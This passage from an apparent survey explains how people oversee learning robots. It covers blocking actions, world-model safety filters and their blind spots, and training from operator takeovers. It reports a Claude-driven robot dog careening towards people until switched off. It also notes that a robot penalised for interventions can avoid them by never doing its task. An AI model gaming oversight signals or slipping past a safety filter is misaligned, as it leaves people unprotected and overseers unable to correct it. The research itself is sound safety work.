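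In that design, the blocker checked only the next action. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also applied it to the predicted future, to catch dangers that the robot cannot avoid by changing only its next action. In one test, a puck slides towards a target and must not enter a forbidden area on the way. In the easy version, the puck can stop in a single step. In the hard version, its top speed is 0.025 units per step and it can change speed by only 0.002 units per step, so stopping from top speed takes 13 steps and about 0.15 units. A blocker that checks only the next step would detect the danger only when the puck could no longer stop in time.

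Before each action, Xu and colleagues' program ran the current policy forward for several steps in four dynamics models, and four blockers scored every predicted state. If the highest average score passed a threshold, a planner looked for other actions with good predicted rewards and little predicted danger. A blocker without lookahead protected the easy puck but failed with the hard puck, a simulated arm and a four-legged walker. With lookahead, both versions of the puck had almost no catastrophes. The program has to look at least as far ahead as the robot needs to stop, so someone has to know roughly how far that is. Looking further took more computing time and prevented few extra catastrophes.

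Lookahead also makes labelling quicker. The overseers marked only the obstacle as unsafe, and the model identified which approaches led to it. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and the oversight lasted three to five hours per task. In a simulator, the puck can touch the obstacle without causing harm, but if the obstacle were a person, the overseer would have to mark the last moment at which the robot could still stop, which requires more judgement.

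By 2026, researchers were using learned predictions of this kind on real robots. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm with a many-jointed robot hand while an operator watched, ready to take over using a pedal. A model learned to predict the chance that the operator would be in control at the next step, and training steered the policy away from actions that made this likely. On a drawer-pulling task, the operator ended up controlling 1.8% of the steps, compared with 11.3% for the same system without the model. The hand then opened the drawer unaided in 19 of 20 attempts with the model and 15 of 20 without it.

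Each figure comes from one operator and one training run, so some of the difference could be luck. The operator's rule was also to take over only when the hand was about to drop something or leave its workspace. With a looser rule, a predicted takeover might not indicate danger, since *Q-OIL* (2026) found that operators tend to step in when a robot stops making progress.

Other current systems look much further ahead than one step. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a type of safety filter that learns inside a *world model*, a dynamics model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show. Each image in the training recordings is labeled for whether it shows a failure. From these recordings, the filter learns to estimate how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid, and a second policy learns to steer away from such failures. In principle, this covers both the slipping pot and the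 hand in the way. AnySafe adds a way for users to show the filter a picture of a situation to avoid, without retraining it.

### Asking for help when unsure

Most of a robot's actions come nowhere near danger, so watching all of them wastes the overseer's time. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the overseer could take a break while the agent stays in familiar situations and return when it approaches a new one. A common way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several networks on the same data. Their outputs tend to differ more in situations unlike those in the data, so the robot can signal for help when the differences are large.

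If the kitchen robot asked about 5% of its 12,000 motions and each answer took 10 seconds, the overseer would spend 1 hour and 40 minutes answering questions instead of 200 hours watching. But if the questions covered only 24 of the 25 dangerous motions, the robot would carry out the remaining one with nobody watching. Saunders and colleagues therefore require that a program that decides when to call the overseer never miss a catastrophe. For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching.

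Disagreement between networks cannot guarantee this, because networks that learned from the same data can make the same mistake. They might all treat the cord caught around the pitcher as an ordinary cord. Saunders and colleagues point out that in some environments the program could hold back an unfamiliar action until a person has time to judge it. Waiting is fine when the robot is in front of a closed drawer, but it can be dangerous when the robot is holding a hot pan over somebody's foot.

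In some recent systems, an AI model answers the robot's requests instead of a person. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot that gets into trouble tries to repair the situation with skills it learned from demonstrations. A value model, which estimates how well the task is going, signals when to request a check. A general-purpose AI model then judges whether the repair worked, and the system discards the attempt after three unsuccessful retries. Training can therefore continue without a person, but the AI model checks for success, not safety, and does so after the robot has moved. A robot working near people would need a safety check before it moved.

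People also still approve actions in advance. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 operated a robot dog. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*, a researcher connected the laptop, typed the first prompt and then mainly approved commands and the move from one task to the next.

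Having a person approve commands also has limits. Anthropic reports that in the first round of the project, in August 2025, a robot dog careened towards a team of coders until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off, before it hurt anyone. The dog was following its command. Checking that command beforehand would have helped only if the checker had foreseen where the dog would go, so somebody still needed to be within reach of the switch.

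### Judging imagined behaviour

Each of these methods leaves a person responsible for a machine that may be about to do something dangerous. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that simulates the dangerous behaviour instead. ReQueST first trains a dynamics model on recorded behaviour. The model then generates simulated behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. These labels train a reward model to predict how the person would label any step. The agent uses both models to plan.

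Random imagined behaviour would mostly be dull, so ReQueST searches for four kinds that are worth a person's time:

- behaviour about which several copies of the reward model disagree;
- behaviour that the reward model rates highly, in case it has mistaken something bad for something good;
- behaviour that it rates as very bad, which supplies examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

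For each kind, the program looks for the sequence of states and actions τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how well the sequence fits the kind and p is its probability under the dynamics model. The constant λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be. If it is too low, the person may have to judge impossible scenes, and if it is too high, the person sees only ordinary ones.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained from a corner near the goal, far from the trap, and then started from the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour the agent had tried never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. This was an easy case, because a position in a square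 is just two numbers and the program could query any point directly. A simulated user also answered every query without mistakes. To gather data for the dynamics model, the agents first moved at random, which could hurt someone in a kitchen.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addressed several of these weaknesses. The agent saw a 3D arena through a camera and had to collect three apples. In one version, it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, under instructions to stay safe. The dynamics model was trained on their recordings and then used to generate short video clips. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging the clips, drawing a curve for each one to show how good or bad each moment was, with low values close to the edge.

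A standard model-free agent learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened when contractors slipped off while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent rarely fell, but it collected only two apples on average.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and trained the models again, with fresh judgements. The new agent was about as safe as before. Recordings of the approach to the edge were enough to train it, much as pictures from just before each impact were enough for the crashing drone. This is good evidence for learning from precursor events, but the method only works if there are visible signs of danger beforehand. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The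 cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there is no almost-dropped state to label. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that what the robot learns also applies to porcelain ones.

ReQueST took 170 hours of labour, more than the Atari experiments, though for a harder task. Its main advantage is that people could label danger from video, with no machine waiting for them to react. Most of the 170 hours went on recording one arena, and newer world models may reduce that part. *DreamDojo*, a robot world model, learned first from 44,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view and then from a small amount of data from the robot. It produces about 11 frames a second, which is fast enough for a person to interact with it.

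Robot developers have begun to use world models for this purpose. In *Hi-WM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an operator takes over inside a world model and corrects a simulated robot, and the corrections then train the real one. *HIER* likewise combines imagined attempts with human correction, starting from a few demonstrations. Both mainly aim to make robots succeed more often, so they show that people can correct a robot's imagined attempts, but not yet that this prevents injuries.

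### When the prediction is wrong

Lookahead and imagined practice both fail if the model predicts the wrong future. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that small errors can build up over a long prediction, and that a planner may favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that compares a thousand ways of carrying the pan past the cook will tend to pick one where the model wrongly predicts that she will stay still.

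Safety filters that learn inside a world model inherit its errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) identifies blind spots that lead such filters to allow unsafe actions, and tests a remedy that adjusts the filter based on observed errors in the model's predictions. The tests cover only a simulated car and a simulated arm.

The opposite error, needless blocking, can come from how a world model compresses camera images into a short code. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines what happens when a safe situation and a dangerous one receive the same code. If a pan of cold water and a pan of boiling water get the same code, the filter has to allow both or block both, whatever its threshold. The model has to learn the difference, for example by training on safety labels as well as images.

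Many of these errors arise because the training data has too few examples of failure. *WALL-SS* (2026) points out that if nearly every closing of the gripper in the data leads to a successful lift, the model can learn that closing the gripper always attaches the object. Someone practising in such a model would never see the pot slip. WALL-SS therefore adds recordings of human corrections, and keeps the robot's mistake alongside the corrected version from the same starting point.

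*FailureGen* (2026) uses recordings of real failures to generate more failure videos. For example, it turned a recording of a reel falling outside a bin into a video of the same failure in another scene, with different objects. Human reviewers checked the generated videos because a world model can also produce failures that could not happen.

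## Working out what an intervention says was wrong

When an overseer blocks an action, the label is clear because she has rejected one proposed movement. A takeover is harder to interpret. The log records when she took the controls, but the robot's mistake came earlier, and it may not have been dangerous. She may have taken over because the robot was moving a pan of boiling water toward the cook's elbow, or because it could not open a drawer and she lost patience.

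A program that learns from takeovers therefore has to work out when the mistake began and whether it put anyone at risk. Researchers have developed several methods for estimating the timing, but have done less work on identifying why the person took over.

### Copying the correction

The simplest method trains the robot to copy what the person did after taking over, and ignores everything the robot did before that. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as a variant of DAgger, an older way to train robots by imitation.

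A policy that copies a person's demonstrations makes small errors. These lead it into situations the person never demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. DAgger addresses this by letting the partly trained robot act and recording what the person would do in the situations it reaches. At each step, the robot carries out either its own action or the person's, chosen by a weighted coin toss. Kelly and colleagues argue that this can spoil the data, because someone whose steering works only part of the time feels a lag in the controls and tends to overcorrect.

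In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person takes over when she sees the robot enter an unsafe situation, steers it back to a safe one and returns control. While she is in control, the program stores pairs (oₜ, aₜ), where oₜ is what the robot sensed at step t and aₜ is what she did. It then retrains the policy on these pairs together with the original demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by how often the car left the road or hit something. They also tested it on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver watching.

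Safety during training depends on the person, so Kelly and colleagues say the method does not suit tasks in which she cannot quickly recognise danger and react. The method also teaches only recovery, so a robot could learn to right a tilting cup perfectly and still tilt it on every trip.

### Learning from the time before a takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also used what the robot did before the takeover. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that a person leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it is not. The method therefore treats undisturbed behaviour as good enough and the last few steps before a takeover as bad.

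The method learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. High scores are bad, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest score. Given a threshold B, the recordings turn into three inequalities:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for undisturbed steps, except those just before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) > B for the steps just before a takeover;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for steps at which the person was in control, where a is her action and a′ is any other action.

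Q is a score that only has to satisfy the inequalities, as Spencer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer version of the paper. They call Q a value function, but unlike the Q in Q-learning, it does not predict future reward. Training penalises each violation by its size. If B is 0 and a bad step scores −0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and the program adjusts Q to raise that score.

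Under their assumptions, Spencer and colleagues prove that the two inequalities containing B can be enough to teach a robot to stay where nobody needs to intervene. An emergency stop could therefore supply the data, even if nobody steers the robot afterwards. They also prove that a policy trained only on corrections can copy them almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. (Other methods reward the robot directly for avoiding interventions.)

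The two methods performed more similarly in a test on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 560 steps of driving, 223 of them by the person. Expert Intervention Learning needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them by the person, but it drove more smoothly. On a measure of jerky steering, it scored 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for a human driver. HG-DAgger weaved because it had learned mostly from sharp swerves. But HG-DAgger also kept slightly further from obstacles, 0.44 metres on average against 0.40, so this test shows that Expert Intervention Learning brought a gain in smoothness more than in safety.

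The driver in that test was told to intervene as consistently as possible. In a later simulation, Spencer and colleagues replaced her with a program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. Both methods then stopped improving at a lower level of performance.

### How far back the fault lies

In Expert Intervention Learning, someone has to decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 for the model car because it planned its route 15 steps ahead and had usually been heading for trouble for that long when the person took over. There may be no similar basis for choosing the number for a robot carrying a cup.

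Suppose that a robot logs its state ten times a second while it carries a full cup. The cup stays level until 10.0 seconds, then starts to tilt, and the overseer takes over at 12.0 seconds. The labels depend on how many steps the method marks as bad:

| Time | Cup | 5-step window | 30-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9.0 s | Level | Good | Good |
| 9.0 to 10.0 s | Level | Good | Bad (wrong) |
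| 10.0 to 11.5 s | Starting to tilt | Good (wrong) | Bad |
| 11.5 to 12.0 s | Tilting further | Bad | Bad |

The short window marks 15 steps of tilting as good, including the fault itself, while the long one marks ten steps of harmless motion as bad. A 20-step window would be right here but wrong for the next takeover if the overseer took half a second or four seconds to react.

The short window's error is probably harder to correct with more data. The robot carries cups level on hundreds of trips that nobody interrupts, and the correct labels from those trips can outweigh a few that wrongly mark level carrying as bad. But if it tilts a cup only before takeovers, the short window will mark the start of the tilt as good nearly every time.

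*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) lists several reasons for late takeovers. The overseer may be distracted, or the error may be too small to notice until it has built up. She may also wait to see whether the robot recovers, especially once she trusts it. The delay makes her corrections less useful. If she grabs the wheel just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

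Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delayed corrections on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the overseer so they could control the delay. They trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of prompt and late corrections. Runs ended early about three times as often after training on the late ones.

### Allowing for late reactions

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, dates from October 2026. It asks the overseer how late each takeover was, on a scale of four coarse levels, because people are often inaccurate when they have to give exact numbers:

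| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot has made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly |
| 2 | It will crash within ten steps, has slowed down a lot or has missed a clear chance to finish |
| 3 | The run will end unless the person acts at once |
| 4 | The robot has crashed, or the person cannot prevent the run from ending |

The method then learns a cost for every action by comparing pairs of short recordings. Suppose recording A ended in a takeover and recording B did not. If the overseer was at least as slow to react during A as during B, A must contain the worse behaviour. Without this condition, the method could assign a higher cost to a slight tilt that an attentive overseer corrected than to a larger one that a distracted overseer missed.

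If C_A and C_B are the total costs of the two recordings, the model's probability that A is worse is

P(A worse than B) = e^(C_A) / (e^(C_A) + e^(C_B))

For each pair in which A is worse, the loss is −ln P. If the model assigns a cost of 3 to A and 1 to B, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it reverses the costs, P is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises A's cost relative to B's.

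Nobody has to decide which steps within A were at fault. Suppose each recording is three seconds long. Recordings with and without a takeover both include a cup held level, so a high cost for tilting would distinguish them much better than a high cost for holding it level. Over many pairs, the high cost should therefore end up on the tilt, however long the tilt lasted before the overseer reacted.

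A second loss keeps the costs realistic. The program adds random errors to the person's actions and trains the model to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of its error. The policy then learns to copy the person's corrections and to keep its cost low everywhere else.

People supervised the training in three simple driving simulations. On a simulated highway, the termination rate, which is the share of runs that ended because the car crashed or left its proper part of the road, was:

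| Method | Termination rate | Average distance (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 130 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 510 |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 928 |
| The same, with rough lateness labels | 0.58 | 706 |
| The same, without extra unsupervised runs | 0.50 | 833 |

Zhu and colleagues tried Expert Intervention Learning with windows of 5 and 30 steps before a takeover. They got poor results when they marked all 30 steps as bad, and also when they marked everything outside either window as good. They finally marked steps as good only if they came more than 30 steps before a takeover, much as the drone researchers had ignored the pictures between the start of a flight and the crash. The car still crashed or left the road every time. The test was hard for this method because takeovers came later as training went on, while Spencer and colleagues'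 driver had tried to be consistent.

For a robot near people, 0.50 is a better guide than 0.34, because the lower figure includes data from unsupervised runs, where some of the examples came from crashes. The advantage was also smaller on the other two roads. At a roundabout, the termination rate was 0.24, compared with 0.30 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.36 for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the rates were 0.40, 0.44 and 0.45 respectively. All the tests were in simulation, so we don't know how well people supervising a real robot would judge how late they had intervened.

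The lateness scale also doesn't record why a person took over. Level 2 includes both a robot that slows down a lot and one that is about to crash. A cost function that penalizes both is useful for teaching good driving, but a safety constraint should forbid only the crash.

### Takeovers when progress stalls

People often take over because a robot is struggling. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) bases its method on the idea that people step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, meaning a difficult part of a task, and hand back control once it is through. Fitting a peg into a narrow hole is a bottleneck, for example, but missing the hole hurts nobody.

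In November 2026, *Q-OIL* examined such decisions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained an expert policy for each task and used it to estimate, at every step, how close the robot was to success.

People tended to take over after the robot's progress had levelled off or reversed. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not they took over. A model based on stalled progress identified 61% of interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. However, only 17.5% of its alarms were correct, so it is still a crude model of when people intervene.

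People's corrections were often poor. During 83% of them, the robot approached its goal more slowly than it would have under the expert policy, and during 30% it moved further away. The participants steered with a 3D mouse and sometimes had a different solution in mind than the robot, such as gripping an object from the other side. Progress toward the goal is also a misleading measure of safety corrections, because pulling a pan back from the cook's elbow would count as a bad correction if it moved the pan away from the sink.

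We cannot estimate from this study what share of takeovers in a real kitchen would be about danger, because participants stepped in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the simulation contained nobody to hurt. The study does show that people take over many times even when there is no danger. Many takeovers therefore have nothing to do with danger, and a program that treats them all as warnings will learn mostly about things other than danger.

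Suppose 8 of the kitchen robot's 40 takeovers prevented a burn or a collision, 24 freed it when it was stuck, and 8 corrected its style. If a program marks the 20 steps before each takeover as dangerous, it will produce 800 labels, of which at most 160 concern danger. Some of the others could make the robot less safe. For example, if the robot waits for the cook to pass, an impatient overseer may take over, and the program would then label the waiting as dangerous.

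Q-OIL's own training method treats corrections as hints. It adds a small bonus to the reward for steps when a person was in control, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions without requiring it to copy them. The bonus must not spread to the steps before the takeover, or the robot would learn to value the situations in which it needed help. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of future reward and leaves the bonus out of the one it uses to look ahead. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of its attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. These results measure task success, and the bonus is the same whether the person intervened to prevent a burn or to free a stuck drawer.

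### Predicting when people will step in

A model of people's decisions might help to recover their reasons. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. Most people would intervene because they expect it to break the jar. They would be less likely to bother if the jar were plastic. In their model, the probability of a takeover is

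P(takeover) = Φ(G − c)

G is how much better the person's own action would be than the one she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when G = c.

Suppose G is 3 for the glass jar and 1 for the plastic one. If taking over requires little effort (c = 0.5), the overseer does so 99% of the time for glass and 69% for plastic. If it requires more effort (c = 2), the overseer does so 84% of the time for glass and 16% for plastic. When both jars are equally common, glass accounts for 59% of takeovers in the first case and 84% in the second. Making takeovers harder would therefore give cleaner data about danger, but the overseer would also let the robot hit 16% of the glass jars instead of under 1%, which is unacceptable if the jar stands for a person.

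Korkmaz and Bıyık's program learns the robot's policy and the person's expectations together, by fitting the formula to recordings of when people did and did not step in. In a study with ten people and a real robot arm that had to push a block through a matching hole, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. In a separate experiment with one operator, the arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of training.

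The formula uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot recovers. Q-OIL's results suggest this omission is serious. A single wasted step does little harm, so G may be as small at the thirtieth step of a stall as at the first, although people are much more likely to have taken over by then.

G also combines every kind of loss into one number. A lost minute and a small risk of a burn could have the same G, so we could predict perfectly when someone will step in and still not know why. The University of Southern California, where the researchers work, explains the model with a full and an empty glass of water. People are more likely to protect the full one, but a robot whose camera cannot see the water would have trouble learning why from the takeovers.

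### Drivers who take over as a matter of taste

Cars with driver assistance provide many more takeovers to study, and a lot of them reflect the driver's taste. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), based on a study on German roads, explains that drivers have to watch these systems closely in case the car reaches a situation it can't handle. This attention also makes them notice whenever the car drives differently from how they would, and they take over to adjust it.

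*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026) describes one driver whose car slowed down for two lower speed limits. He pressed the accelerator four times and later explained that he would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. If a program treated those takeovers as warnings, it would learn that slowing down for a speed limit is dangerous.

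Schwager and colleagues instead used takeovers to learn each driver's preferences. To allow for late reactions, their program first moves the start of each pedal press earlier by half the length of the press, up to 3 seconds. It therefore estimates the delay from the correction itself, whereas Zhu and colleagues ask the person. The program then averages the driver's speed with the system's, because people tend to overreact.

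Forty-three people tried the program in a driving simulator. On average, they adjusted the ordinary system for 55% of the driving time and the adaptive one for 23%. Their satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5. Everyone drove the ordinary version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The high figure for the ordinary system fits Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, because pressing a pedal takes almost no effort.

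The simulated route contained no situations that the system could not handle, so the researchers could treat every takeover as a preference, including accidental ones. Drivers who had intervened by mistake found it difficult and irritating to make the car unlearn what it had picked up. Schwager and colleagues conclude that a system for real roads would have to classify the reason for each takeover before learning from it. A robot that learns safety constraints needs the same step, but it would learn only from takeovers prompted by danger.

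### Separating danger from slowness and taste

The most direct way to find out why someone took over is to ask. Zhu and colleagues point out that people can rate their lateness after recording is finished, and they could give a reason in the same session. The kitchen robot's overseer could watch a clip of each of her 25 blocks and 40 takeovers and choose between "danger", "stuck or slow", "preference", "accident" and "not sure". At 20 seconds per clip, she would need about 22 minutes for 200 hours of operation. She might misremember some of her reasons or describe impatience as caution, but the labels would still be much better than treating all 65 as dangers.

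Separate controls, such as a red button for danger and a joystick for everything else, could record the overseer's reason for each intervention as it happens. Spencer and colleagues' proof suggests that the button presses alone could be enough to learn from. In an emergency, though, people grab whatever is closest, so someone should still check the joystick takeovers. A narrow rule for when to take over, like the one the operator followed in Yin and colleagues' experiment, also helps.

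When nobody has recorded the reason for an intervention, the log may contain clues. If the robot had stalled, the overseer was probably helping it along. Danger is more likely if the robot was making good progress when she took over, as when the pan was moving briskly towards the sink and neared the cook's elbow. An overseer who then pulls the arm back is more likely to have seen a danger than one who pushes it forward. The distance to the nearest person and the load in the gripper are also evidence.

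None of these clues is reliable on its own. A robot that has stalled with a slipping pot of boiling water is both stuck and dangerous, and distance sensors would show nothing unusual about a lamp cord caught around a pitcher. It is therefore safer to use the clues to choose which recordings a person reviews first than to discard the rest automatically. Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks separated drivers' voluntary takeovers from those required by the system's design. A driving system's design specifies where it should work, which gives the networks something definite to learn, but a household robot has no comparable list of situations in which someone must intervene.

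The robot can also ask about the specific thing it doesn't understand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested this in a user study where the robot either just requested demonstrations or first named the task feature it was unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applied the idea to comparisons, where people choose between possible motions. Participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The robot lacked information about how to treat a laptop in one task and how to treat a person in the other. Some participants first received an explanation that named the missing feature.

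After a takeover, a kitchen robot could use the same approach to ask whether the problem was the pan's distance from the cook or the robot's slow pace. But naming two possible causes may lead the overseer to pick one when the real problem was something else, such as a loose pan handle. The form should therefore also let her describe a danger that the robot has no label for.

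## Training the robot to avoid interventions

The most direct way to use interventions is to penalize the robot for each one, so that training steers it away from whatever led to them. People then don't have to describe the danger or label individual steps. Robots have learned to follow sidewalks, insert pegs and stop for people this way, some within 20 minutes. But a robot can also avoid interventions by never doing its task, and even one that does its task well may not have learned what was dangerous.

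### Predicting disengagements on a sidewalk

Developers who test mobile robots already record every *disengagement*, when a person switches off the robot's autonomy and takes over. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used such records to train a small wheeled robot to drive on sidewalks. A person followed the robot with a remote control and disengaged it when it hit an obstacle or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy back on.

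Every half metre, the robot stored its camera image, its steering command and whether autonomy was on. Six hours and 17.4 kilometres of driving produced 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres. A neural network learned to predict the probability d̂ that the robot would be disengaged at each step, given the current image and a series of future steering commands. Because disengagements were a small part of the data, the researchers made half of the sequences in each training batch end in a disengagement.

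To drive, the program searched thousands of steering sequences for one with a low cost:

cost = Σ [ d̂ + α (a − g)² ]

The sum runs over the planned steps, a is the steering command, g is the direction the user wants at a junction, and α sets how much that direction matters. The robot carried out the first command of the best sequence, then planned again from a new image. The test routes had no junctions, so the researchers set α to zero, which left avoiding disengagements as the robot's only goal.

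On 2.3 kilometres of sidewalk that it had never seen, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy that copied the recorded driving, except for the last two metres before each disengagement, averaged 13.4 metres. An earlier reinforcement learning method, which received a reward of −1 for each disengagement, averaged only 2.0 metres. All three learned from the same data, so the penalty alone did not guarantee good driving. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the earlier method without its original code, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

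After the robot trained on data from another 1.3-kilometre stretch, its average distance between disengagements there rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, although this was its second attempt at the same sidewalk. The robot controlled only its steering, so it could not avoid disengagements by stopping. Most robots can stop, so penalising interventions is a less reliable way to teach them useful behaviour.

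### A reward of −1

*RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied the penalty to robot arms. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, with no reward for completing the task. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on everything the robot and the person did.

In principle, this also determines how far back the fault lies. Suppose an overseer always takes over once a cup has tilted past a certain angle, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The last step before the takeover gets a value of −1. The step before that gets −0.99 if the robot could no longer have levelled the cup, but 0 if it could, because Q-learning assumes the best available action in the next state. With enough experience, the penalty reaches back to the action that made the takeover unavoidable, whether that was 5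 or 30 steps earlier. An overseer with erratic timing disrupts this by sometimes taking over when the robot has already begun to recover, which penalises a good action.

In the main real-world test, an arm used camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It started from five imperfect demonstrations, and a person watched and corrected it with a 3D mouse whenever it seemed to be doing badly. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. In a second task, unfolding a cloth, the arm succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

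RLIF's advantage over copying is that people can often recognise a mistake that they could not correct well themselves. In one simulation, the overseer was a program that scored only about 20 when it controlled a two-legged walker itself, on a scale where 100 was the reference for expert walking. When it intervened on actions that a good judge rated as poor, RLIF scored 103, while HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, scored 12. RLIF scored only 34 when a poor judge chose the moments to intervene, and 19 when they were random. RLIF learned from the timing of the interventions, so it depends heavily on people intervening at the right moments.

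People are not very consistent about when they intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

RLIF has also done worse in later comparisons. It performed poorly when a real arm had to insert a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was probably because the operator could not see the plug well enough to intervene accurately. In *Q-OIL*, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

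GAINS addresses inconsistent timing by estimating a range of possible outcomes for each action, where RLIF estimates only an average. The robot then picks the action whose worse outcomes are least bad. Without this caution, a simulated robot arranging boxes committed 28 more safety violations during training. GAINS also gives a reward of 10 for completing the task, so the robot has a reason to do more than avoid interventions. On two real tasks, it reached a success rate of over 90% within 35 to 60 minutes.

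### Seven minutes of supervision

Mobile robots can learn from even less data if training uses the person's corrections as well as the interventions. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor with obstacles and people walking. They also trained that robot and a four-legged one to follow a person.

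When someone overrules the robot, the program trains its value estimate towards −1 for the robot's proposed action and +1 for the person's action. It spreads these values to other steps with the usual update rule, without any reward from the task. It also trains the policy to copy the person's actions. The positive value discourages the robot from doing nothing. For example, if the person pushes the joystick forward whenever the robot hesitates, moving forward gains value.

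Each robot made five decisions a second for 2,000 steps, so it needed about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. Peng and colleagues compared the results with a policy that copied a similar amount of human driving. In the corridor, with 20 trials per task, the success rates were:

| Task | Copying a person | Learning from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Drive along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
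| Pass a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for someone who suddenly appears, then continue | 60% | 100% |

In all 20 trials, the four-legged robot also kept track of a person who turned sharply, although nobody had made such a turn during training. The copying policy lost the person every time.

These are impressive results for seven minutes of supervision, but the robots were not yet safe enough to leave alone with people. The delivery robot failed in 2 of 20 attempts to pass a walking person. A failure could be a collision or just getting stuck, and the success rate does not show which.

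### The lander that would not land

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examine what a robot can learn from interventions alone. They describe the overseer by a function φ(s, a), the probability that she intervenes when the robot takes action a in state s. For example, if the action is moving a pan towards the cook, φ is 1 if she always stops the robot and 0.5 if she notices only half the time.

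For any policy, let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the robot spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Its intervention rate is then

I = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. Training a robot to avoid interventions means looking for the policy with the lowest I, and there may be many of them. Pronovost and colleagues picture all the achievable values of d as a solid with flat sides. If I is the height above a table, the best policies are the points where the solid touches the table. It may rest on a single corner, which means one best policy, or on a whole face, which means a great many.

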